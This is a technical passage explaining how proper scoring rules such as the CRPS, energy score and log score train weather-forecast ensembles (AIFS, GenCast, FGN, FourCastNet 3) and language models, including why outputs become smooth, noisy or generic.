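|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws of 0 or 20 mm | 7.5 | 5 | 5.13 |
| Both 10 mm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One always 0 mm, the other always 20 mm | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row of the table shows that if two members are coordinated so that one is always dry and the other always wet, they get a perfect fair score without containing any more information about the weather. The fair CRPS is therefore fair only if the members are independent of one another. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) shows that this can be a problem in practice for some networks that correct an existing ensemble and let its members exchange information. Training these networks on the fair score can appear to improve the forecasts while giving them too much spread. The paper's remedy is a network that processes each member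 separately and shares information across forecast times instead.

The fair CRPS has another weakness, even when the members are independent. If all members but one exactly equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls and four members forecast 20, 20, 20 and 500 mm. The average distance from the outcome is 120 mm, and the second term subtracts exactly 120, so the ensemble gets a perfect score of 0 despite the 500 mm forecast. Lang and colleagues were concerned about this because networks usually train with low-precision numbers, which makes exact matches more likely.

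Their almost fair CRPS mixes the two versions:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS

With α = 0.95, the value they chose, the four members above score 1.5 instead of 0, so training again pulls the stray member toward the outcome. However, this α also slightly rewards too little spread. In the normal example, the best-scoring spread is about 2% below the true spread with four members and 5% below with two.

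### How AIFS-CRPS learns to use noise

ECMWF's AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, began as a network trained on squared error. For AIFS-CRPS, Lang and colleagues kept most of its design and changed what it had to learn. Their preprint appeared in December 2024, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the journal version in 2026. A training step works as follows:

1. The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, taken from ERA5.
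2. The training program makes two or four copies of the network with identical weights, and gives each copy its own random numbers. A small network transforms these numbers, and the result adjusts the calculations in the main network's middle layers.
3. Each copy produces a forecast for six hours later. All copies start from the same weather, so only the random numbers can make their forecasts differ.
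4. The almost fair CRPS compares these forecasts with the one state that actually followed, separately for each variable at each point, and training adjusts the shared weights to lower the total.

ERA5 has only one outcome for every starting state, so the network has to learn the alternatives from other occasions when the weather looked similar. If half of those days were dry and half had 20 mm of rain, a network that ignored the random numbers and always forecast 10 mm would score 10 on average. One that used them to forecast either 0 or 20 mm would score about 5. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes this as learning to shape the noise. No copy receives another's random numbers or forecast, so the copies can't coordinate.

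After 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps, Lang and colleagues trained the network on two consecutive steps, then on progressively longer forecasts of up to 72 hours, and finally on ECMWF's more recent operational analyses. They trained a version with a grid spacing of about 110 km using four ensemble members, and a version with a spacing of about 30 km using only two, to save computing time. After training, either version can produce any number of members.

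Training on longer forecasts had made the predictions of squared-error networks smoother. The CRPS gives ensemble members credit for differing from each other, so a member that averages over possible storm positions may be closer to the outcome but loses that credit. AIFS-CRPS could therefore be trained on three-day forecasts without the same pressure to blur.

Lang and colleagues mapped north–south winds about 1.5 km above the ground in forecasts started on 1 March 2024. The squared-error AIFS still had much of its detail after one day, but its map was visibly smoother after ten. Single members of AIFS-CRPS had no visible blur at either time, even in the version with the 110 km grid. The same difference appeared in averages over 12 starting dates, where the squared-error network steadily lost energy at small scales and AIFS-CRPS did not.

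### Results against the physics-based ensemble

The sharp forecasts from AIFS-CRPS were also mostly more accurate than those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from the two systems from February to September 2024, starting both from the same set of perturbed conditions. AIFS-CRPS was 5% to 20% better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. The version with the finer grid also did better on most surface variables when checked against weather stations.

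It was worse in the stratosphere, where the training loss gave errors little weight. Its rain forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse toward the end of the 15-day range, probably because the members had become too similar.

Elsewhere the members differed too much. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface outside the tropics, the spread was larger than the error of the ensemble average, and the two matched less closely than in the physics-based ensemble. Lang and colleagues think the starting conditions caused this. ECMWF exaggerates some of the differences between them to give its physics-based ensemble enough spread, and AIFS-CRPS, which had smaller errors, probably didn't need the extra spread. In the team's first tests, smaller perturbations improved the match. A proper score can teach a network the right spread for the conditions it trains in, but AIFS-CRPS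 trained from identical starting states and then forecast from perturbed ones.

The network also remained stable in 46-day forecasts, although it had never trained on forecasts longer than three days. It had smaller systematic errors than the physics-based system. After Lang and colleagues removed each system's systematic errors, AIFS-CRPS was still better for many variables two to three weeks ahead, and about equal after that.

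### Why diffusion produces sharp maps

GenCast, the Google DeepMind model of Price and colleagues, produced sharp ensembles a year earlier with a different method, although its training loss seems like it should lead to the same smooth maps as before. GenCast is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. During training, it receives a real weather map with random noise added, along with the two preceding weather states, and has to recover the clean map. The loss is a squared error, weighted by the amount of noise.

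It would if the network had to remove all the noise at once. For the day that will either be dry or have 20 mm of rain, the table shows the answer that minimizes expected squared error when the network sees a noisy value of 5 or 15 mm, for three amounts of noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best answer for a noisy 5 mm | Best answer for a noisy 15 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 9.95 mm | 10.05 mm |
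| 10 mm | 5.4 mm | 14.6 mm |
| 5 mm | 0.4 mm | 19.6 mm |

When the noise is heavy, the noisy value gives almost no information about whether the day was wet, so the best answer is close to the overall average of 10 mm. With less noise, a value of 15 mm is much more likely to have come from a wet day than a dry one, and the average over the remaining possibilities is close to 20 mm.

GenCast makes a forecast by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step moves the map part of the way toward the network's current estimate, and the next step treats the result as a slightly less noisy map. Early estimates are blurry averages, but small random differences push the map toward one possibility, and later estimates average over fewer alternatives. The final map shows either a dry day or a wet one. Different random numbers may lead to the other outcome, and in this example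 half of the forecasts would be wet.

Squared error therefore still makes the network predict an average at every step. The forecasts are sharp because the procedure computes many averages in succession and selects among the possibilities at random along the way. GraphCast makes no random selection, so it averages over all the possibilities.

Price and colleagues show the effect in forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Even 15 days ahead, individual GenCast maps of humidity were sharp and had realistic amounts of energy at every scale. The average of 50 such maps was blurry, much like GraphCast's single forecast. A user of an ensemble can therefore still get the smooth map by averaging the members.

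Averaging also distorts quantities that a user calculates from the map. If a storm is equally likely to bring a 20 m/s wind from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, although a gale is certain. GraphCast, which predicts the two components of the wind, had a large bias toward low wind speeds for this reason. A GenCast user can calculate the speed for each member and then average the speeds, which leaves almost no bias.

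In tests on 2019 data, GenCast had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Price and colleagues left rain out of these results because they did not trust ERA5's rain data. They judged each system against its own analysis. This is common practice, but Wessel and colleagues' results for record heat show that the choice of reference can matter a great deal. GenCast's spread usually matched its errors well.

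A diffusion model has to run its network many times for each forecast step, while a CRPS-trained network runs once. The single run also makes it easier to train a CRPS network on several steps in a row, whereas GenCast, a diffusion model, was trained only on single 12-hour steps. ECMWF built ensembles of both types, and the ECMWF Newsletter reports that AIFS-CRPS was more accurate in its tests. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a later Google model that was also trained on the CRPS.

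### What ECMWF runs in late 2026

AIFS-CRPS became AIFS ENS, which ECMWF put into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of AIFS ENS replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts of up to 15 days, four times a day. On the same day, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of four outside models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

Version 1 used the almost fair CRPS at each grid point as its training loss. Version 2's loss splits every map into a smooth part and the remaining fine detail and applies the almost fair CRPS to each. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) describes this loss. The number of ensemble members used in training is less clear. ECMWF's user guide gives four, but ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* describes two processors per copy of the network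 and four per ensemble, which implies two members.

ECMWF also runs AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time. The earlier single-forecast AIFS minimised squared error, and *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* (Alexe, Lang and colleagues) called its smoothing excessive. Version 2 of AIFS Single is somewhat less smooth and has more realistic vertical air movements. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) notes that these improvements did not lead directly to better scores, as earlier developers of high-resolution models had found.

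These networks all still depend on the physics-based system, because they were trained on its past estimates of the weather and start each forecast from its current estimate. When ECMWF was preparing to upgrade that system in 2026, Clare and colleagues found that the new starting conditions raised the old AIFS's errors in surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF therefore retrained the networks on the new data and upgraded them and the physics-based system on the same day.

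A third system, AIFS-SUBS, forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It is still experimental, though ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a notice of 4 December, reports that it now runs in real time and that its charts are public. It forecasts in steps of 24 hours instead of six, so it needs about 40 steps to reach week six instead of more than 150, and errors have fewer chances to build up.

Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, adapted it from AIFS-CRPS and its almost fair score. They trained it with four members, first on single days and then on three days in a row. Training on longer forecasts brought no further gain. (For a companion model in a forecasting competition, ECMWF lists the loss as the fair CRPS, also with four members.)

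Schloer and colleagues tested AIFS-SUBS on 2007 to 2011, which they had kept out of its training. They needed several years because much of the skill at this range comes from events that happen only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings of the stratosphere. In the northern hemisphere, AIFS-SUBS was about as good as the physics-based system from week three onwards, with smaller systematic errors. Its tropical temperature forecasts were notably worse in weeks five and six. It uses about 200 times less energy per forecast, partly because it has a much coarser grid and fewer vertical levels.

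Several weeks ahead, even a perfect ensemble's members disagree about almost everything, so their average is close to normal weather. ECMWF's map for Christmas week 2026, made on 29 November, shows most of Europe about 1°C warmer than usual. ECMWF warns readers to treat this as a shift in the odds, not a precise forecast. An individual member could have a severe cold spell in the same week.

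## Spatial structure and noise in ensembles scored point by point, 2025 to 2026

Training on the CRPS rewarded neural networks for producing distinct, sharp forecasts instead of one smooth average, and other developers soon adopted it. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) lists several global models that followed AIFS-CRPS, along with uses in climate research. But the loss is a sum of separate scores, one for each variable at each grid point. It tests whether the forecast gives the right chance of heavy rain in each of two neighboring towns, but not whether the same ensemble members predict heavy rain in both.

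### Two towns on one river

Suppose two towns stand on the same river. There is a 50% chance that the river will put a metre of water in both towns tomorrow. Otherwise both will stay dry. In a "linked" ensemble, half the members flood both towns and half flood neither. In an "unlinked" ensemble, each town has an independent 50% chance of flooding, so a quarter of the members flood both, a quarter flood neither and half flood only one.

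Both ensembles give each town a 50% chance of a flood. At each town, their members are on average 0.5 m from the outcome and 0.5 m from each other, so both ensembles have a CRPS of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 m. But the unlinked ensemble halves the chance that both towns flood, and it gives a 50% chance to a flood in only one town, which is impossible. A rescue service with enough boats for one town would badly underestimate its risk of running short using the unlinked ensemble.

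Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each grid point would make every map physically impossible but leave the CRPS at its best possible value. A proper score guarantees honesty only about the quantities it scores, which here are the values at each grid point and not the relation between them.

### FGN and its 32 random numbers

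Scoring points separately was less of a problem than one might expect for FGN, a Google DeepMind model. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained FGN on the fair CRPS at separate points, with two ensemble members at a time. They compared its forecasts for 2023 with those of GenCast, which learns the joint distribution of the whole map. FGN had the better CRPS in 99.9% of cases, by 6.5% on average.

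To test how well the forecasts captured links between places, Alet and colleagues divided the maps into blocks between 120 and 3,828 km wide, took the average or the maximum of each block, and calculated the CRPS of those values. This pooled CRPS differs between the two flood ensembles. The actual average level across the two towns is always 0 or 1 m, but half of the unlinked members put it at 0.5 m, so the unlinked ensemble scores 0.31 and the linked one 0.25. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on block averages and by 7.5% on block maxima.

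Some of that lead must come from FGN's better forecasts at single points. But if its errors at neighbouring points had been unrelated, they would have largely cancelled within each block, and the spread of its block averages would have been far too narrow. FGN was also a larger system, with four separately trained networks. A smaller version, with one network trained only on single six-hour steps, still beat GenCast almost everywhere.

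The likely reason is that FGN draws just 32 random numbers for each member at each step and feeds the same 32 into the calculations for every location. All the differences between members, across 87 million output values, have to come from these numbers, so the network can't vary each location independently.

Sharing the numbers doesn't by itself make a network learn how places depend on each other. A network could predict a flood in one town when a number is positive and in the other when it is negative, and its CRPS would still be 0.25 in each. But FGN also applies the same learned weights at every location, so places with similar weather tend to respond to the numbers in similar ways. Alet and colleagues suggest that, under these constraints, learning how places depend on each other may be the easiest way to get each place right. They present this as speculation and say it isn't guaranteed.

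The constraint may also be slightly too tight. In some 15-day humidity forecasts, FGN produced faint honeycomb patterns that matched the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that using only 32 numbers forces false correlations between neighbouring points, and that a few more might help.

### Too much fine detail, or too little?

Other groups had worse results with the CRPS alone. *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI that simulates the atmosphere in daily steps for up to 1,000 years. Its standard loss combines the CRPS with a term for waves of different lengths, and the team trained one version without that term.

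| | CRPS alone | CRPS plus wave term |
|---|---|---|
| Error in 10-year mean temperature | 0.94 K | 0.20 K |
| Error in 10-year mean precipitation | 0.65 mm/day | 0.34 mm/day |
| Ensemble spread divided by error, day 5 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.97–1.00 |

The version trained on the CRPS alone had too much variation at small scales. The model uses each day's output as the next day's input, so noise that began in a few variables spread to all of them. This is probably why errors at small scales distorted ten-year averages so much.

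*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar noise in a model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries. Training on squared error made showers too smooth, while training on the CRPS alone broke them into speckle, with too much energy at wavelengths below about 10 km. Adding a CRPS computed on the field's wave components gave the results closest to the region's physics-based model. The comparison isn't quite even, because the CRPS-only version skipped the last stage of training, on longer forecasts, but its excess energy was already present six hours ahead.

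In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite fault, writing that CRPS-trained models have too little energy at fine scales. They cite a 2024 study of a simplified model of atmospheric jets. Bonev and colleagues also report blurring at short wavelengths in NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a neural network and is trained on the CRPS.

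These findings are compatible, because the CRPS doesn't determine how a map's energy divides among wavelengths. An ensemble with the right distribution at every point also has the right average squared value there, and the sum of those values over the map equals the total energy of all its waves. The total is therefore correct, but the long waves can have too little energy and the short waves too much, or the reverse. In the extreme case, shuffling a perfect ensemble spreads the uncertain part of the energy evenly over all waves. Real weather has very little energy in the shortest waves, so even a small shift from long waves to short ones can look like a lot of noise.

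The direction of a network's error probably depends on its design. The two models with excess noise both draw random numbers separately for different locations. ACE2.5 draws 32 at every grid point, and the Nordic model draws four at each of 284,000 mesh points. These draws give the network fine-scale variation, but a pointwise score does little to give that variation spatial structure. Alet and colleagues note that AIFS-CRPS also draws random numbers separately by location. Kossaifi and colleagues' model, ATLAS, instead draws one set of 3,328 numbers for the whole globe.

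ATLAS also has a separate source of blur. It forecasts on a one-degree grid, and a second network, trained on absolute error, restores the finer detail. Like squared error, absolute error weakens detail that the network can't predict. In a case study of Storm Dennis, a version of ATLAS that didn't use the CRPS had slightly too little energy at wavelengths below about 200 km, roughly the scales where the second network supplies the detail. The cleanest test of the role of noise would be to train one network twice on the CRPS alone, changing only whether the random numbers are local or global.

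### Scores for several places at once

The energy score extends the CRPS to many quantities together:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the full list of outcomes, X and X′ are independent draws from the ensemble, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences). When the list contains only one quantity, the score equals the CRPS. The score is strictly proper for the joint distribution, so in principle it penalises both a wrong distribution at one place and a wrong relation between places.

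The variogram score compares places in pairs. For places i and j, it is

(|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

and the scores for all pairs are then added up, usually with p = 0.5. It tests whether the forecast difference between two places is typically as large as the real one. The table gives expected scores for the two towns, where lower is better.

| Ensemble | CRPS at each town | Energy score | Variogram score |
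|---|---|---|---|
| Linked (correct) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Unlinked | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one town always floods | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Both towns always flood | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |

The last row shows that the variogram score can miss errors in the levels themselves. An ensemble that predicts a flood in both towns with certainty gets a perfect score, because the difference between the towns is always zero, as it should be. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so it should be used with a score that checks the levels, such as the CRPS.

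The energy score does penalize an ensemble for getting the correlation between places wrong, but the penalty can be very small. Suppose sea levels in two towns each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An ensemble with the right distribution for each town but no correlation between them has an expected energy score of 0.86, only 4% worse than the correct ensemble's 0.83. Its variogram score is more than four times as high as the correct ensemble's, at 0.24 against 0.05.

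Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, encountered this difference in forecasts for real coastlines. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. They compared its 500-member ensembles with random draws from the same calendar week in past years.

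The model had a better CRPS than these draws at all four lead times. Its energy score was better at the shorter lead times and about equal at the longer ones, but its variogram score was worse at all four. Random past weeks are hard to beat on the variogram score because they preserve the usual relations between gauges. The model's largest deficit on this score was for the pair Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

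When Howard and Barnes shuffled the members separately at each gauge, the energy score hardly changed, but the variogram score changed a lot. An evaluation using only the CRPS and the energy score would have missed the problem. The study doesn't show that training on the CRPS causes the problem, because diffusion models have a different loss.

To test whether more data would help, they used a toy model of the atmosphere, made up of 40 numbers in a ring, that can generate unlimited data. They trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years. In five-day forecasts, CRPS skill and variogram skill both improved with more data, but variogram skill stayed lower. In ten-day forecasts, CRPS skill kept improving while variogram skill stayed near zero.

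An ensemble that used the toy atmosphere's own equations had a much smaller gap between the two skills. Howard and Barnes conclude that the weakness is specific to learned models and not general to ensembles. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the same equations had produced the "truth" in the experiment, and no physics-based model of the real atmosphere or ocean has that advantage.

### Repairs and their costs

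AIFS-CRPS controls noise with a filter. The network predicts a change and adds it to a copy of the current state, so noise in the current state would otherwise pass into the next one. The filter removes the finest detail from the copy, and the network has to produce that detail again at each step. Filtering takes little computation, but the modeller has to choose the cutoff, and the loss still doesn't penalise a poor spatial pattern. Bonev and colleagues found that fine-scale energy still built up in AIFS-CRPS. In their own model, FourCastNet 3, they stopped adding the prediction to the current state.

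FourCastNet 3 also changes the loss by splitting each map into waves that fit around the globe and adding the CRPS of every wave's coefficient to the usual pointwise CRPS. With only two towns, the waves are the sum and the difference of their water levels. The difference is always zero in reality, so the loss penalises the unlinked ensemble for giving it other values.

In 15-day forecasts, FourCastNet 3 kept the energy at each wavelength within about 20% of the true value, and its forecasts stayed stable for 60 days. Its accuracy was close to GenCast's. Bonev and colleagues credit the network's design as well as the loss. The extra loss term takes little computation, and Nordhagen and colleagues noticed no increase in total computing time from theirs. But researchers have to choose the term's weight, and Nordhagen and colleagues' forecasts still had some speckle, which they thought more tuning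 might reduce.

ACE2.5 and NeuralGCM apply the energy score to each wave separately. Two numbers together give a wave's strength and position, and the energy score treats them as a point on a plane. ACE2.5 scores waves of every length this way, but NeuralGCM scores only those longer than about 500 km, which may help explain its blur at shorter wavelengths. At its finest scales, ACE2.5 reproduces 86% of the precipitation energy in its training data, compared with 36% for an earlier version trained on squared error. ATLAS scores only the strength of each wave and leaves its position to the pointwise CRPS.

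The wave term also helps to correct a flaw in the fair CRPS, which can let a single member stray without penalty. A stray value at one point also changes the waves, which adds to the loss. McGibbon and colleagues and Kossaifi and colleagues therefore did not need ECMWF's almost fair version.

Another fix is ECMWF's multi-scale loss, which scores the smooth part of a map and the fine detail separately. In tests with AIFS-CRPS, Lang and colleagues found that it controlled small-scale variation better without making the forecasts less skilful.

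Even with these additions, several ensembles have too little spread, including the Nordic model and the CRPS version of ATLAS. Kossaifi and colleagues suspect that the error term of the CRPS dominates its spread term during training. Overfitting could also be a cause, because a network that has partly memorised its training data learns a spread that matches its small errors on that data, and this spread is too small for its larger errors on new weather. Nordhagen and colleagues saw this pattern in their model. McGibbon and colleagues found that an 800-million-parameter version of ACE2.5 had 12% to 31% too little spread in the first five days, while the standard 46-million-parameter version was within 4% from the third day onwards.

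Scoring each wave separately also misses some errors in spatial structure. A cold front is sharp because many waves line up at the same place, and an ensemble can have the right distribution for every wave, and for every point, without lining them up correctly. The energy score of the whole map would penalize this error in theory, but perhaps only slightly. In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026) add local detail to coarse climate projections with a model trained on the energy score in stages. The model starts with maps of 8 by 8 cells and doubles the resolution until it reaches 128 by 128, so each stage has a simpler distribution to learn.

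## Next-word training and generic text, 2015 to 2026

Weather ensembles scored one place at a time can give the right probabilities at every place and still get the relation between places wrong. Language models also learn from scores on individual tokens, but in principle they avoid this problem because each prediction takes into account all the text before it.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it is trained on a huge collection of documents. At each position in a document, it uses the text so far to give a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the log score for the actual next token.

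The two towns on one river flood together or stay dry together at even odds. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of a flood in the first town, learns what happened there, and then gives the chance for the second. Someone who knows the towns flood together says 50% and then either 100% or 0%, for a total log score of 0.69. Someone who thinks the towns are independent says 50% both times and gets a worse score of 1.39. The CRPS at each town would be the same for both forecasters, because before any outcome is known, both give each town a 50% chance of flooding.

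The same multiplication of probabilities works for text:

p(whole text) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a strictly proper rule scores each next word given the text so far, a model gets the best score only if its distribution over whole texts is right.

If reports of the three-town storm that begin "The storm hit town" continue with A in 40% of cases, B in 35% and C in 25%, the prediction with the best expected log score is those same percentages. A program that samples from them writes "A" four times in ten and never writes a blend of the three. Unlike squared error on a map, the log score is best when the prediction matches the full distribution, so averaging can't explain bland text at this stage. A sampled sentence is more like one member of an ensemble,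 since it names a specific town but doesn't show how likely the others were.

### The likeliest reply fits every question

Early chatbots did produce generic text, but for a different reason. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "what is your name" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91 per token. "My name is Robert" ranked much lower, at −1.55. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but four stock replies, including that one and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's output.

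The system didn't sample its replies. It used beam search, which builds many candidate replies word by word and keeps the most probable ones. Suppose that after some question the stock reply has a probability of 0.10, and ninety specific replies have a probability of 0.01 each. The stock reply is ten times as likely as any other, although 90% of the probability is on specific replies. How often a user sees it depends on how the program chooses:

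| Choice of reply | Share of stock replies |
|---|---|
| Sample from the probabilities | 10% |
| Sample at temperature 0.7 | 23% |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 53% |
| Always take the likeliest | 100% |

(Temperature is a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1. It raises each one to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales them to add up to 1. Programs normally apply it word by word, but here it applies to whole replies.)

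Specific replies vary from question to question, but the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that "I don't know" is plausible after almost any question. A system that always picks the most likely reply can therefore end up giving everyone the same one. The closest weather parallels are the dry map of the three towns and the radar maps that forecasters found too bland, which also came from picking the most likely values.

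Li and colleagues' remedy was to favour replies that are likelier after this message than in general:

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

λ sets the strength of the penalty on common replies. With λ = 1, a stock reply that has a probability of 0.10 after any message scores log(0.10/0.10) = 0. A specific reply with a probability of 0.01 after this message and 0.0001 in general scores log(0.01/0.0001) = log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty also falls on ordinary fluent wording, which led to ungrammatical replies, so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first few words. In a second version, they generated candidate replies in the usual way and reranked them, partly by how well the message could be guessed from each reply.

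On Twitter conversations, the second version raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. It also raised the number of different word pairs per word written from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred its replies to the original system's by a small margin, but they had been told to prefer specific replies. Specific replies weren't always relevant. When a film character said "I'm losing my grip", the first version answered, "I'm the only one in the world."

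Li and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective for the dull replies, but they trained their networks on the ordinary log score and used the new formula only to choose replies afterwards. Their results are therefore better evidence against the usual way of choosing replies than against the training objective. They considered sampling but preferred finding the right objective to adding noise to a wrong one. This underrates sampling, because if the model's probabilities are right, sampling gives stock replies as often as people do.

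### Searching for the most probable text

The effect is stronger in longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to generate 5,000 continuations of web documents, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted how many ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step.

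| Source of the text | Ended in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Likeliest next word each time | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling from all words | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Sampling from the top 95% | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Loops reinforce themselves because each repetition of a phrase makes the model give a higher probability to repeating it again. Human writers keep moving to less predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that they do this to avoid stating the obvious, and that models which predict one word at a time are bound to favour generic wording.

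Writers' efforts to be interesting may partly explain why their text differs from the most probable text, but the most probable sequence can be unlike any normal one even without such efforts. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which practically never happens. Predicting one word at a time also doesn't force a model toward the most common text, since next-word probabilities can represent any distribution over texts.

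In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that likelihood training itself gives too much probability to repeats and frequent words, and they disagree that how words are chosen is the main cause of dull text. Their alternative training method penalizes repeats and frequent words, and it made text less repetitive even with beam search. A trained model can have such a flaw because it only approximates the best distribution. But GPT-2's sampled text in the table loops no more often than human text, so the flaw can't be large enough to cause dull text by itself.

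Sampling from all words has the opposite fault. If GPT-2's probabilities were perfect, its samples would have about the same perplexity as human writing, but their perplexity is much higher, at 22.7. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) traces this to the log score's infinite penalty for giving zero probability to a word that then appears. Training can't establish which words are impossible, so the model gives every word a little probability. The paper calls this hedging, but it isn't strategic, because an honest forecaster also gives some chance to anything they can't rule out. These small probabilities add up when the model generates text. If 0.5% of the probability at each step is on words that make no sense, 63% of 200-word passages will contain at least one. After such a word, the passage no longer resembles the training text, and later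 predictions get worse.

The usual remedy is to remove unlikely words. Holtzman and colleagues' nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. This can remove too many words. After "Donald", a version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 96%, so a 95% cutoff removed every other word. Hewitt and colleagues instead set a minimum probability for each word, lower it when many words are plausible, and never remove a word with substantial probability.

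No cutoff works well if valid and invalid words are mixed together. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this problem in 14 language models. The models put too much probability on a few valid continuations and left the others in a long tail with invalid ones. A cutoff that removed the invalid continuations also removed much of the variety.

### Training on other proper scores

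The log score is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability of what happened. This makes it practical for whole texts, because adding up squared errors over every possible text is infeasible. Shao and colleagues avoided that sum by scoring one token at a time, which let them train on the Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score is the probability of the actual token divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared token probabilities, and higher is better.

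All three scores have the same best answer, but the networks didn't come equally close to it. Among networks trained from scratch for translation and summarisation, those using the log score learned fastest and did best, and those using the Brier score came last. Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score gives a stronger training signal early on. Indeed, when a network starts with equal probabilities for 32,000 tokens, the gradient for the correct token's raw score is about 1 with the log score and about 0.00006 with the Brier score. Shao and colleagues also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log score.

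Switching from the log score to the Brier score during instruction fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's English-to-German BLEU score from 25.42 to 29.15. The 13-billion-parameter version improved only from 29.35 to 29.54. The smaller model was still better at writing and role play when fine-tuned with the log score.

In a separate test on a small translation model, the log score got considerably worse as the Brier score and BLEU improved. As in the football example, two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect models differently. Here, the choice of score also changed which imperfect model the training produced.

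These gains don't show that the Brier score gives better probabilities, because the translations and summaries came from beam search and the tests therefore measured the likeliest output. A model with sharper probabilities might do better on such tests even if it describes the range of human writing less well. An earlier loss, which isn't proper because it deliberately makes a model sharper than its data, improved one summarisation model by almost as much as the Brier score did.

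### Too uniform or too varied

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-word training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how this affects the variety of a model's answers. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. For the ninety-one replies above, that chance is 0.10² + 90 × 0.01² = 0.019. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises it to 0.28, about 15 times as high. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a ratio that is above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied.

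Training on limited data can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied. Suppose people split 50–50 on a question, and two models trained on different small samples learn 60–40 and 40–60. The two models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for people, so each model is slightly too uniform. Now suppose people split 80–20, and a model that began at 50–50 has only reached 65–35. Its answers match 54.5% of the time, compared with 68% for people, so it is too varied.

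Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the model's excess log score, which is how far its expected score is above the best possible. The model's variety must therefore approach the human level as the excess approaches zero. But the bound is loose, since an excess of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1, about five times the matching probability of 0.019 in the example.

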